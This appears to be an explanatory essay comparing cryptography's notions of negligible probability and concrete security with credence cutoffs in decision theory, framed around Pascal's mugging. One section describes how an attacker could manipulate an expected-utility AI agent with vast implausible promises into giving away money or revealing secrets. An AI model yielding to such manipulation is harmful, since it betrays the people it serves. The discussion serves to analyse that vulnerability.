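# Negligible probability in cryptography, and what it teaches about probability cutoffs for AI agents

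## Tiny probabilities in decision theory and in cryptography

In cryptography, the probability of breaking a system is negligible if it is small enough for the system's designers to disregard. In theory, "negligible" describes a function that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the secret key gets longer. In practice, it describes a fixed number, such as 2^-128, which designers choose based on an attacker's possible resources and how often the attacker could try.

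Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a similar idea. Some philosophers propose that an agent should treat any outcome whose probability is below some cutoff as impossible. This matters for AI because an agent without a cutoff might do whatever a stranger wants in return for a promised reward that is vast but wildly implausible.

### Expected utility and Pascal's mugging

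The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility maximisation. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

Petra Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life counts as one unit, A's expected value is 1 and B's is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so an agent that maximises expected value gives to B, even though B will probably save no one.

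A Charity Z with a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people also scores 10, so it beats A by the same margin as B does. Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism: for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some larger utility U such that a p chance of U is better than u for certain.

*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, turns this into a problem about extortion. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows (^) are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7,625,597,484,987 layers, and 3^^^^3 goes one more step of the same kind.

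The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky worried that this might not be enough to dismiss the threat. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for assigning probabilities to hypotheses, gives a hypothesis a starting weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Describing magic powers from outside the Matrix takes a long program, so the weight is tiny. But a short program can compute 3^^^^3, so threatening 3^^^^3 people instead of three adds very little to K. The stakes can therefore grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky gives the example of a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1. Multiplying that number by 3^^^^3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

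Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply to the wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that the infinities cancel out. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post replied similarly that paying the mugger might be just as likely to kill people as refusing. But the mugger's stakes are finite, so this reply works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. If they differ at all, the difference times 3^^^^3 is likely to outweigh everything else in the calculation.

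A person would laugh and walk off. Yudkowsky imagined instead an AI that used some bounded version of Solomonoff induction and acted on whatever it calculated, and asked, "Would an AI that lacks these instincts be exploitable by Pascal's Mugging?" He left the question open. He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or space, but thought this a hack. The same penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation.

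### Why a large enough promise wins

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with more manageable numbers. Bostrom's Pascal has an unbounded utility function, meaning that there is no ceiling on how good an outcome can be: 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and so on without end. The contents of his wallet are worth one happy day. His credence (his degree of belief) that the mugger has magical powers and will use them to keep any promise is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The mugger promises 10^18 extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain, less the wallet, is

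10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands it over. A more sceptical Pascal with a credence of 10^-30 would only have obliged the mugger to promise 10^32 days. In general, if paying costs c and the credence is p, the offer looks worthwhile as soon as the promised utility U is greater than c/p. With unbounded utility some such U always exists, so zero is the only credence that a mugger cannot outbid.

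This arithmetic assumes that p stays fixed as U grows, and Pascal partly recognizes this. Early in the dialogue, he allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet, then says he would put the chance of 2,000 times much lower. If his credence always fell at least in proportion as the promised payoff grew, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. To get around this, Bostrom's mugger first asks Pascal how likely the mugger is to keep any promise, however extravagant, and then names a figure. In Yudkowsky's argument about program length, the credence does fall as the promise grows, but much too slowly to offset the larger payoff.

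A bounded utility function would also stop the escalation. If no outcome can be worth more than B, an offer whose probability is below c/B is not worth accepting, whatever it promises. The protection depends on B, and Kosonen notes that a very high bound still leaves verdicts that look fanatical. With a bound of 10^18 happy days, for example, Bostrom's Pascal would still hand over his wallet.

Vipul Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026), applies the argument directly to AI agents. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to do something, X, that leads to an outcome the agent dislikes, with utility U(O) below zero. The attacker promises a reward R for doing it. If the agent gives the promise credence p, the expected utility of X is

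p × U(R) + U(O),

and a large enough R makes the total positive. Say X costs the agent 1,000 units and the agent thinks the promise has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Then any reward worth more than 10^15 units changes its decision. The attacker never has to deliver, and X could be giving away money or revealing a secret. As Patrick Kaczmarek puts it in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, "You need only make the lie 'big enough'". All of this concerns an agent that really does maximise an unbounded expected utility. How closely any particular AI system resembles one is a separate question.

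### Treating small probabilities as zero

The direct remedy is a credence cutoff, ε. In the simplest version, the agent assumes that outcomes with a probability below ε will not happen, and maximises expected utility over the rest. If ε is 10^-12, Pascal's credence of 10^-16 counts as zero, and the mugger's offer is worth −1 no matter how many days he adds to it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* that it would be foolish to change one's actual credence to zero. The agent keeps its credence and uses zero in its place only when making the decision at hand.

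The usual complaint about a cutoff such as 10^-12 is that it is hard to say why it should not be ten times larger or smaller. Rethink Priorities raises this complaint about one in 1,000, one in a billion and one in 10 billion. Two proposals in the literature differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, which does not inspire confidence. The French naturalist Buffon, in a 1777 argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, was willing to disregard any probability at or below 1 in 10,000. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

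Ordinary behaviour gives a rough upper limit for ε. People routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them, as Lewis (2023) observes in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, so Buffon's figure looks much too high as a general rule. This doesn't settle how far below one in a million the line should go.

### Keys, guesses and attackers

Cryptographers routinely disregard small probabilities, and they too have to say which ones. Suppose two people encrypt their messages with a shared secret key, a random string of λ bits (zeros and ones). Anyone with the key can read the messages. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^λ of them. The number λ is called the security parameter, and increasing it makes the scheme harder to attack.

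An attacker, or adversary, can intercept a message and try every key until one produces something sensible. A few schemes resist this, and the best known is the one-time pad, which needs a fresh key as long as the message. But an attacker with unlimited time can break schemes that use short, reusable keys by trying every key.

In the textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, Mike Rosulek credits the mathematician John Nash with seeing very early that a scheme can be secure even if a computation could find its key. Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency in 1955 that such a scheme could be secure "in a practical sense" if the computation were long enough. He added that the designer can easily defeat a search through all 2^λ keys by making λ large. The letters remained classified until 2012, by which time others had built the field on the same idea.

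Even when a search would take too long, the attacker can guess. A single guess takes almost no computation and is right with probability 1/2^λ. A larger λ makes this probability smaller but never zero, so a cryptographer who tolerated no chance of a break could not use these schemes. Rosulek reasons that an attack with success probability 2^-128 should not really count as an attack, that one with success probability 1/2 should, and that the cutoff has to be somewhere in between. This cutoff is the success bound, δ, which is the largest probability of a successful attack that the designer will allow.

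### Powers of two and the union bound

Cryptographers write these probabilities as powers of two because keys consist of bits. Since 2^10 is 1,024, or about 10^3, every ten steps in the exponent correspond to roughly three decimal places. The comparisons in the last column are from Rosulek and are approximate.

| Power of two | In decimal | About as likely as |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 10^-3 | a full house in five-card poker |
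| 2^-20 | 10^-6 | a royal flush |
| 2^-28 | 4 × 10^-9 | winning this week's Powerball jackpot |
| 2^-40 | 10^-12 | royal flushes in two consecutive games |
| 2^-60 | 9 × 10^-19 | the next meteorite to hit Earth landing in a given square about 2 cm wide |
| 2^-128 | 3 × 10^-39 | guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt |

On this scale Buffon's threshold is about 2^-13, and the credence of Bostrom's Pascal is about 2^-53.

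An attacker will usually get more than one try, and the tool for dealing with this is the union bound. It is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances:

Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B),

and likewise for any larger number of events. The events do not have to be independent. The price of this generality is that the sum can be too high, because it counts cases where two events happen together twice. For half a million separate one-in-a-million risks, the union bound gives 0.5. If the risks are independent, the true figure is about 0.39.

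Rosulek applies the union bound to an attacker who makes q attempts to predict a random λ-bit string, where the system draws a new string each time. The exact probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 1/2^λ)^q, and the union bound gives a simpler upper bound of q/2^λ. If the attacker instead tries q different keys against one fixed key, q/2^λ is the exact probability, as long as q is no more than 2^λ. In that case 2^40 guesses, about a trillion, are enough to try every 40-bit key, but they find a 128-bit key with probability only 2^40/2^128 = 2^-88, or about 3 × 10^-27.

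So whether a probability is small enough to disregard depends partly on how many times somebody can try. Pascal's 2^-53 is minuscule as the chance that a single guess succeeds, but a key that only has 2^53 possible values is weak. Rosulek, using cloud computing prices from October 2018, estimates that one processor cycle costs about 2^-48 dollars. If each guess took 256 cycles (a made-up but not absurd figure), trying all 2^53 keys would cost 2^53 × 2^8 × 2^-48 = 2^13 dollars, a little over $8,000.

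Cryptographers can use calculations like this to justify the numbers they choose. Suppose a designer expects an attacker to manage at most 2^60 guesses and wants the overall chance of a break to be at most δ = 2^-40. If guessing is the best attack available, the key needs 100 bits, because 2^60/2^100 = 2^-40. Someone might well dispute the 60 or the 40, but they would be arguing about computers, money and the damage a break would do.

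It is less clear what a dispute about ε would be about. The chance of guessing a 100-bit key is 2^-100 because of how its owners picked it, whereas Pascal's 10^-16 reflects how much he trusts a man in an alley. Rethink Priorities illustrates the difference with roulette. At a well-regulated casino, the chance of red is 18/38, or about 47%. At an unfamiliar casino, a gambler might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that it always lands on black. The gambler's credence in red is then about 24%, which is not the chance of red in either case.

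Cryptographers have an established way to justify which probabilities they treat as negligible, starting from an attacker's resources and how often the attacker can try. Can the designer of an AI agent justify a credence cutoff in the same way?

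## Negligible functions

In the theoretical sense of the word, whether a chance is negligible depends on how fast it shrinks as the security parameter λ grows.

### The definition

Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, give the standard definition. For a function f with no negative values, such as a probability, it comes to this. The function f is negligible if

for every c > 0 there is an N such that f(λ) < 1/λ^c for all λ ≥ N.

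A function f is negligible if, for every power c, however large, there is some point N after which f(λ) stays below 1/λ^c. A larger c may require a larger N.

The definition allows positive probabilities only because N is chosen after c and can depend on it. If a single N had to work for every c, then at λ = N, f would have to be below 1/λ, 1/λ^2, 1/λ^3 and so on, which is possible only if f is zero there.

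Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2023) work through the case c = 5. The function 2^-λ is below 1/λ^5 from λ = 23 onwards, λ^(-log2 λ) from λ = 33, and 2^-√λ from about λ = 3,500. All three functions are negligible. 1/λ^6 also passes the test for c = 5, but it is not negligible because it fails for c = 7.

Rosulek uses an equivalent definition, in which f is negligible if λ^c × f(λ) tends to zero for every constant c. This means that f shrinks faster than any fixed power of λ grows.

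### From Nash's letters to the 1980s

Judging a cipher by growth rates goes back at least to Nash's 1955 correspondence with the National Security Agency, transcribed as *John Nash on cryptography*. Nash proposed classifying ciphers by how the work of computing the key increases with the key's length. The increase is exponential at best and, he thought, a small power of the length, such as the square or the cube, at worst. He gave the example of substitution ciphers, where the attacker can work out the key one piece at a time. He conjectured that the growth is exponential for almost all sufficiently complicated ciphers, but said he could not prove this and did not expect anyone to. The computer scientist David S. Johnson, in a 2012 history of the subject, notes that Nash mentioned small powers but did not generalize to polynomials.

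Nash also sent in a design for a cipher machine. The NSA rejected it in March 1955, judging in an internal memo that it "affords only limited security". That judgment has held up. *The Cryptography of John Nash* describes two attacks that Rivest, Shamir and their students found after the letters became public. The machine shuffles bits among n positions, and with n = 256 its key is almost 4,000 bits long. The first attack requires an attacker who can choose the messages, and the time and data it needs grow as n^2. The second requires only some known messages and their encryptions, but the time and data it needs grow something like 2^√n, which is much faster for large n. Ignoring constants, however, 2^√n is smaller than n^2 for every n from 2 to 255 (at n = 100, it is 1,024 compared with 10,000), so the second attack is faster at any size Nash's machine was likely to have.

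Nash was writing about the effort an attack takes, not its probability of success. Probability became central in the early 1980s, when cryptographers began proving theorems of the form "if this mathematical problem is hard, then this scheme is secure". Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret*, considered an attacker who sees an encrypted message and tries to guess some yes-or-no fact about it. The attacker's advantage is how much more likely this guess is to be right than a blind one. They called a scheme ε-secure if no attacker could get an advantage of ε. (This ε is a limit on the attacker's advantage, not the credence cutoff of the previous section.) They built a scheme that was ε-secure for every "non negligible" positive real number ε, so "negligible" still described a number rather than a function.

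In *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, Blum and Micali (1984) describe how the bound on an attacker's advantage changed from a fixed number to a function of the seed length. They had a method for stretching a short random seed of k bits into a long sequence whose next bit nobody could efficiently predict. They proved that anyone who could predict it could also solve the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believed to be hard. An earlier version of the paper stated that, for a fixed ε, no efficient attacker predicts the next bit with probability above 1/2 + ε. But the proof supported a stronger result, because it converted a predictor with advantage ε into a discrete logarithm algorithm whose running time was polynomial in k and 1/ε. Blum and Micali credit Andrew Yao as the first to see the importance of this dependence on 1/ε.

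Suppose the advantage shrinks as the seed gets longer, say ε = 1/k^3. Then 1/ε is k^3, so the discrete logarithm algorithm still runs in polynomial time and the contradiction still holds. The same is true for any other power. But if the advantage shrinks faster than every inverse power of k, 1/ε outgrows every polynomial, and the algorithm is too slow to produce a contradiction. The proof therefore rules out every advantage except negligible ones. This is why the advantage in the published theorem is below 1/Q(k) "for all polynomials Q, all sufficiently large k". *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) already used the same formula, with k as the security parameter.

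### Why polynomials

Theorists count a program as efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in λ. This convention is rough, as Rosulek acknowledges. A running time of λ^1000 qualifies, while λ^(log log log λ) does not, even though with base-2 logarithms that exponent is only 2 when λ is 65,536. Polynomials are useful because repeating an efficient procedure a polynomial number of times gives another efficient procedure. An attacker who is allowed one attempt is therefore allowed λ attempts, or λ^42, so a useful definition of "too small to matter" must still hold over any polynomial number of attempts.

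Negligible functions do survive it, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let each attempt succeed with probability at most f(λ), where f is negligible, and let the number of attempts q(λ) be at most λ^d once λ is large. By the union bound, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most q(λ) × f(λ). Now take any power c. Since f is negligible, the definition also applies to the larger power c + d, so f(λ) < 1/λ^(c+d) for all large enough λ. Therefore

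q(λ) × f(λ) < λ^d × 1/λ^(c+d) = 1/λ^c.

Since c could have been anything, the product is negligible too.

The converse explains why the definition is not stricter. If the chance of success per attempt, f, is not negligible, then for some c it is at least 1/λ^c at infinitely many values of λ. At each of those values, an attacker who makes λ^c independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. So if attempts are independent, the negligible probabilities are exactly those that a polynomial number of retries cannot make large.

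A function that is not negligible exceeds some inverse polynomial at infinitely many values of λ, but not necessarily at every large λ. Boneh and Shoup give the example of a function that equals 1/λ when λ is even and 2^-λ when λ is odd. It is not negligible, yet an attacker with this success rate almost never succeeds against long keys of odd length. *The negligible, the noticeable and the overwhelming*, a page of course notes from the University of Tartu, reserves "noticeable" for functions that stay above some inverse polynomial at every sufficiently large λ. It warns that some writers use "non-negligible" for this stronger property, while others use it for any function that is not negligible.

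The sum of two negligible functions is negligible, which lets a cryptographer combine different lines of attack. In an exercise from the University of Tartu, the attacker gets one guess at a master key and as many guesses as time permits at another key. If each guess has a negligible chance of success, so does the whole attack. The notes call the choice of cutoff "somewhat arbitrary", since λ^-80 counts as non-negligible, but defend it because negligible functions stay negligible under operations like these.

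A scheme with this property can also stay secure as computers get faster. Fuller (2016), in *CSE 5852*, describes this as having a series of algorithms, one for each value of λ, and moving along the series as computing improves. Suppose that honest users need λ^3 steps to encrypt a message, that the best attack needs 2^λ steps, and that everyone's computers become eight times faster. Honest users can double λ from 128 to 256 and wait no longer than before. The attacker now needs 2^256 steps on a machine that is 2^3 times faster, which takes as long as 2^253 steps on the old one, so the attack is 2^125 times slower than before.

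### The definition at real key lengths

None of this determines how large λ has to be before the guarantee means anything. Here are the values of five functions at λ = 128, a common key length, and at λ = 2^24, or about 17 million.

| Function | Negligible? | At λ = 128 | At λ = 2^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-λ | yes | 2^-128 | 2^-16,777,216 |
| 2^-√λ | yes | about 2^-11 | 2^-4,096 |
| λ^(-log2 λ) | yes | 2^-49 | 2^-576 |
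| λ^-20 | no | 2^-140 | 2^-480 |
| λ^-100 | no | 2^-700 | 2^-2,400 |

For a 128-bit key, λ^-20 is 2^-140 and λ^(-log2 λ) is 2^-49, so the first is far smaller even though only the second is a negligible function. In general, the two equal 2^(-20 log2 λ) and 2^(-(log2 λ)^2). The negligible function is therefore smaller only when log2 λ is greater than 20, which means a key of more than 2^20 bits, over 8,000 times as long as a 128-bit key.

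λ^(-log2 λ) is not an artificial function. It is the chance of guessing a key of (log2 λ)^2 bits in one attempt, and a scheme with such keys appears among the exercises from the University of Tartu. A designer who set λ to 128 would be handing out 49-bit keys. At the 2018 cloud prices used earlier, and again assuming 256 processor cycles per guess, trying all of them would cost about $500.

λ^-100 is one of the standard examples of a function that is not negligible. Yet it is smaller than 2^-λ, the chance of guessing a λ-bit key outright, at every λ from 2 up to nearly 1,000. Even among negligible functions the order can mislead. 2^-√λ eventually shrinks faster than λ^(-log2 λ), but as the slides from the University of Edinburgh point out, it is smaller only when λ is above 65,536. At λ = 128 it is about 1 in 2,500, a chance that no designer would accept.

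A more extreme case is the function that equals 1 for every λ up to 10^9 and 2^-λ after that. An attacker with this success rate breaks every key of up to a billion bits with certainty. The function is still negligible, because for any c the sceptic names, some N above a billion works. Changing finitely many of a function's values never affects whether it is negligible, and the key lengths anyone will ever use form a finite set.

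No single number except zero is negligible in this sense. A positive number p, treated as a function of λ, is constant, so it is at least 1/λ whenever λ ≥ 1/p and fails the test for c = 1. For example, 2^-128 is at least 1/λ for every λ from 2^128 onward.

The practical sense of the word, in which 2^-128 does count as negligible, often appears alongside the formal one. Boneh and Shoup first explain a negligible advantage as one so small that it might as well be zero in practice, and give 2^-100 as an example. They then give the formal definition, warning that it captures the intuition "only very crudely". The notation can add to the confusion, because authors tend to leave out the security parameter λ. Shoup (2004) gives the formal meaning in a sentence and then mostly drops λ, so readers have to remember that every "negligible" quantity is a function of it.

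### One bound for all attackers

The claim that efficient attackers have a negligible chance of breaking a scheme is ambiguous. It could mean that each attacker's success probability, taken separately, is a negligible function of λ. Or it could mean that there is one negligible function δ(λ) for the whole scheme that every attacker's success probability eventually stays below. Bellare (2002) drew this distinction in *A Note on Negligible Functions*.

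Bellare proved that the claim about a single bound is no stronger if the attackers are countable, meaning that they can be listed as first, second, third and so on. This rules out an endless series of attackers, each a little better than the one before, with no negligible function above them all. Computer programs are countable, since each is a finite piece of text.

The proof is a diagonal argument that adds the attackers one at a time. Let their success functions be f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on, all negligible.

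1. Choose N_1 so that f_1 is below 1/λ from N_1 onwards. Choose a larger N_2 so that f_1 and f_2 are both below 1/λ^2 from N_2 onwards. In general, choose N_i so that the first i functions are all below 1/λ^i from there on. This is always possible, because each of those i functions has some point after which it stays below 1/λ^i, and N_i only has to be later than all of them.
2. Let δ(λ) be 1/λ between N_1 and N_2, 1/λ^2 between N_2 and N_3, and so on. Before N_1, let it be 1.
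3. The function δ is negligible, because its exponent keeps rising and eventually passes any c.
4. Every attacker ends up below δ. The seventh attacker, for instance, is below 1/λ^7 from N_7, below 1/λ^8 from N_8, and so on, and those are exactly the values of δ.

The result can fail for an uncountable collection, such as the collection of all negligible functions. If some negligible δ eventually stayed above each of them, it would eventually stay above δ(λ) + 2^-λ, which is also negligible. But that function is greater than δ at every λ.

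The theorem also holds for a common model in which an attacker can use a different circuit for each value of the security parameter λ, as in Blum and Micali, even though there are uncountably many such attackers. For each whole number d, the most successful circuits with at most λ^d gates, one for each λ, together form a single attacker. At large λ, this attacker does at least as well as any other within the same size limit. There is one such attacker for each d, so these attackers are countable, and a bound that covers them covers every attacker.

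The single bound guarantees less than it seems to, because it only has to hold "eventually". An attacker could try every key if λ is at most 128 and give up otherwise. Its running time never exceeds a fixed (enormous) limit, so it counts as efficient. Its success probability is 1 up to λ = 128 and 0 afterwards, which is negligible. There is an attacker like this for every key length, so at any λ some attacker that counts as efficient succeeds with certainty, and δ(λ) covers that attacker only from some longer key length onwards. δ(128) therefore would not give the chance of breaking a 128-bit key.

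### What this offers someone choosing a cutoff

Under the definition, if the number of attempts can grow as any power of λ, the chance of success allowed per attempt has to shrink faster than any power of λ grows. A fixed cutoff fails because enough attempts will make success likely. With a one-in-a-trillion chance per attempt, a trillion independent attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. A fixed credence cutoff ε for an AI agent has a similar problem. If the agent treats n separate possibilities as impossible because each has a probability just under ε, the probability that at least one of them is real could be nearly nε. To keep that probability small as n grows, ε has to fall faster than 1/n.

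The rule only covers multipliers that grow polynomially, but a mugger's promises grow much faster. Suppose that an agent's credence in a promise halves with every digit in the number of happy days promised. The credence in an n-digit promise is then 2^-n, which is negligible as a function of n. But n digits are enough to promise nearly 10^n days, so the expected payoff is nearly 2^-n × 10^n = 5^n days, which multiplies by five with each extra digit. Yudkowsky's mugger can raise the expected payoff even faster, because 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write.

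The definition also doesn't help a designer choose between 10^-12 and 10^-15, because either number could be the value at λ = 128 of a negligible function or a non-negligible one. Fuller observes that a running time can be polynomial only as a function of something, while a system in use has one key length and faces attackers with a particular amount of computing power. He concludes that anyone deploying such a system has to work with concrete security, which bounds an attacker's chance of success in actual numbers.

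## Concrete security and the meanings of 128 bits

Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway began the study of concrete security in the 1990s. They asked how large the chance of success can be for an attacker with given resources, rather than whether it is negligible for large λ. Bernstein and Lange's *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* describes the definition that became standard, in which the insecurity of a scheme at cost C is the highest probability with which any algorithm of cost at most C breaks it.

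Cryptographers usually divide an attacker's resources into computing time, t, and the number of queries, q, that the attacker makes to the system, such as requests to encrypt or sign a message. A designer can't control how many computers an attacker owns, but can limit q, for example by building a device that stops signing after 2^32 messages.

### Advantage at a stated cost

Success is easy to define when an attacker is trying to find a key, but in many attacks the attacker only tries to tell two cases apart. A coin flip would be right half the time, so the measure of success is the attacker's advantage over a coin flip.

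AES is the standard cipher for encrypting 128-bit blocks of data. To anyone without the key, it should look like a random shuffling of all possible blocks. An attack on this property is a program that queries either AES or a truly random shuffling and then prints 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of printing 1 in the two cases. If a program prints 1 with probability 60% for AES and 50% for the random shuffling, its advantage is 0.1. If a coin flip decides which one it queries, and 1 counts as a guess of AES, the program is right 55% of the time. In general, the advantage is twice the probability of being right, minus one.

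The main theorem of Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway concerns CBC-MAC, a way of using a cipher to compute a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. For an attacker who sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, they proved that

advantage against CBC-MAC ≤ advantage against the cipher + q²m²/2^(l−1),

where l is the block length in bits. The attacker on the cipher gets mq queries and slightly more time. With AES, l is 128. After 2^32 messages of 2^10 blocks each, the last term is 2^64 × 2^20/2^127 = 2^-43. After 2^48 messages it is 2^-11, or about 1 in 2,000. A theorem about negligible functions could not have told the designer to change the key somewhere between those two points.

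The bound on the other term, the advantage against AES itself, is a conjecture. Bellare and Rogaway suggested that this advantage is at most about t/2^128 + q/2^128, with t measured in AES computations. For the older cipher DES, they suggested t/2^55 + q/2^40. The first part reflects trying every key, and the second reflects a known attack that needs a lot of encrypted data.

### Bit security

Budgets and probabilities come in pairs, which makes schemes awkward to compare. Bit security reduces all the pairs to one number. If an attack costs t and succeeds with probability s, the bit security of the scheme is

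the minimum, over all attacks, of log2(t/s).

If guessing is the best attack on a λ-bit cipher key, t guesses succeed with probability s = t/2^λ, so t/s is 2^λ however many guesses the attacker makes.

If an attacker can repeat an attack with independent results, about 1/s runs will probably produce at least one success, so the ratio t/s is also roughly the total work required. Galbraith warns in *Security levels in cryptography* that the reverse need not hold, because an attack that takes t work and always succeeds may have no version that takes only t × s work and succeeds with probability s.

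### Guessing a secret and telling two cases apart

Bernstein and Lange describe an attack on AES that takes very little computation but has a surprisingly large advantage. The attacker asks for the encryptions of 0 and 1, hashes the resulting 256 bits with MD5, and outputs the first bit of the hash. About half of the 2^128 AES keys will produce a 1, but almost certainly not exactly half. Just as the number of heads in 2^128 coin flips typically differs from half the total by something like 2^64, the share of keys that produce a 1 will typically differ from one half by something like 2^-64. Bernstein and Lange calculate that the attack's advantage is almost certainly above 2^-80, whereas under the conjecture an attack that takes so little computation could have an advantage only a little above 2^-128.

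With t close to 1, log2(t/s) would give AES at most 80 bits of security, and probably closer to 64. Yet the attack can't be used to read anyone's messages. Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, discuss the same problem for pseudorandom generators, such as Blum and Micali's method for stretching a short random seed. For any generator with an n-bit seed, there is a test that takes little compute and has advantage 2^(-n/2), so by the usual formula no such generator could have more than n/2 bits of security.

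Their solution is to square the advantage when the attacker has to distinguish two cases. To see why, suppose someone has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + a/2. In N flips, the biased coin produces about Na/2 extra heads, but chance alone moves the count by about √N/2. The bias is detectable only when N exceeds about 1/a². If a = 2^-64, detecting it takes about 2^128 flips.

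An attacker who sometimes knows the answer for certain is in a much better position. The difference shows in two tests for whether a string came from a generator or is truly random.

- Test A recovers the generator's seed in one out of 2^20 cases where there is a seed. Otherwise it reports that it doesn't know.
- Test B always gives an answer, which is right with probability 1/2 + 2^-21.

Both tests have an advantage of 2^-20 by the conventional measure. But one success from test A is conclusive, so a few million runs on fresh strings from the same source will probably be enough, while test B needs about a trillion.

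Micciancio and Walter therefore let the attacker answer "don't know". If the attacker gives any other answer with probability α, and such an answer is right with probability β, the advantage is αβ for finding a secret and α(2β − 1)² for distinguishing two cases. Test A's advantage is 2^-21, because there is a seed to find only half the time, and test B's is 2^-40. If each run takes 2^60 steps, test A puts an upper bound of 81 bits on the generator's security, and test B an upper bound of 100 bits.

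They define the advantage as the share of the uncertainty about the secret that the attack removes, and derive both formulas, approximately, from this one definition. A slight bias towards the right answer on a yes-or-no question removes very little uncertainty, because the amount removed is proportional to the square of the bias.

Squaring doesn't resolve every difficulty that Bernstein and Lange raise. The standard definition covers every algorithm, including ones that nobody could find, and it ignores the work of finding them. They argue that there are algorithms that break AES with high probability in far fewer than 2^128 steps, using tables that someone would have to compute beforehand. Galbraith considers such attacks on elliptic-curve keys irrelevant in practice, because the preparation takes more than 2^128 operations. That seems a reasonable answer for a designer, but the formal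 definition still gives a number that doesn't match the security people actually get.

### Later definitions

Micciancio and Walter supported their definition by showing that it leads to the theorems cryptographers would expect. Watanabe and Yasunaga, in *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, argued that this was not enough because nobody can check a security level by experiment. They wanted a number with a direct meaning. In their definition, a scheme has λ bits of security if winning the security game with probability 0.99 takes a total of 2^λ computation.

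An "inner" adversary carries out the attack, and an "outer" adversary runs it N times and combines the results. The bit security is the minimum of log2(N × t). For finding a secret, N is about 4.6/s, so the result is the familiar log2(t/s) plus about 2 bits. For distinguishing two cases, N depends on how the attack's answers differ between them. Watanabe and Yasunaga measure this with the Rényi divergence of order 1/2,

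−2 ln(√(p_0 × q_0) + √(p_1 × q_1)),

where p_0 and p_1 are the probabilities of answering 0 and 1 in one case, and q_0 and q_1 are the probabilities in the other. N is then roughly one over this quantity. For test A, with "don't know" counted as "random", it comes to about 2^-20. For test B it comes to about 2^-40. So squaring the conventional advantage is right for attacks that give both answers about equally often, and too generous to the designer for attacks like test A.

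The two approaches mostly agree on numbers, and later work showed them to be equivalent. Lee's *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2024) proposed a third definition that handles both kinds of attack the same way. An observer sees only a series of wins and losses, and has to work out whether they come from the real attacker or from a "dummy" that ignores everything the system sends back. The bit security is the cost of producing enough results for the observer to tell which. Fischlin and Gkoumas's *Bit Security of Quantum Key Search* (2025) extended this definition to attackers with quantum computers. It confirmed the common rule that a quantum attacker halves the bit security of a cipher key, so a 256-bit key provides 128 bits.

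### Two 128-bit keys at an effort of 2^100

Even with an agreed definition, people use "128 bits" for different facts about a system:

- **Work:** an attacker needs about 2^128 steps to be nearly certain of success.
- **A single guess:** one cheap attempt succeeds with probability 2^-128.
- **A fixed failure chance:** something goes wrong with probability 2^-128, however much the attacker computes.

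The figures for work and for a single guess are both correct for a good cipher with a 128-bit key, but only the figure for work is correct for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, which cryptographers also label 128-bit.

An elliptic curve has a set of r points and a rule for adding them. The owner of a key picks a secret number a and publishes Q = aP, the sum of a copies of a public starting point P. The standard way for an attacker to recover a without a quantum computer is Pollard's rho, which computes many points of the form uP + vQ until two of them are equal. If uP + vQ = u'P + v'Q, then a = (u − u')/(v' − v) modulo r.

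After t points there are about t²/2 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability 1/r. The chance of success is therefore about t²/(2r) when this is small, and Galbraith gives the fuller formula 1 − exp(−t²/(2r)). With r = 2^256 and t = 2^100, the chance is about 2^-57. A rough estimate usually omits the factor of two, and t²/r gives 2^-56.

Here is how the two keys compare, using t/2^128 for the cipher and t²/2^256 for the curve.

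| Attacker's effort | Chance against a 128-bit cipher key | Chance against a 256-bit curve key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-128 | 2^-256 |
| 2^64 | 2^-64 | 2^-128 |
| 2^96 | 2^-32 | 2^-64 |
| 2^100 | 2^-28 | 2^-56 |
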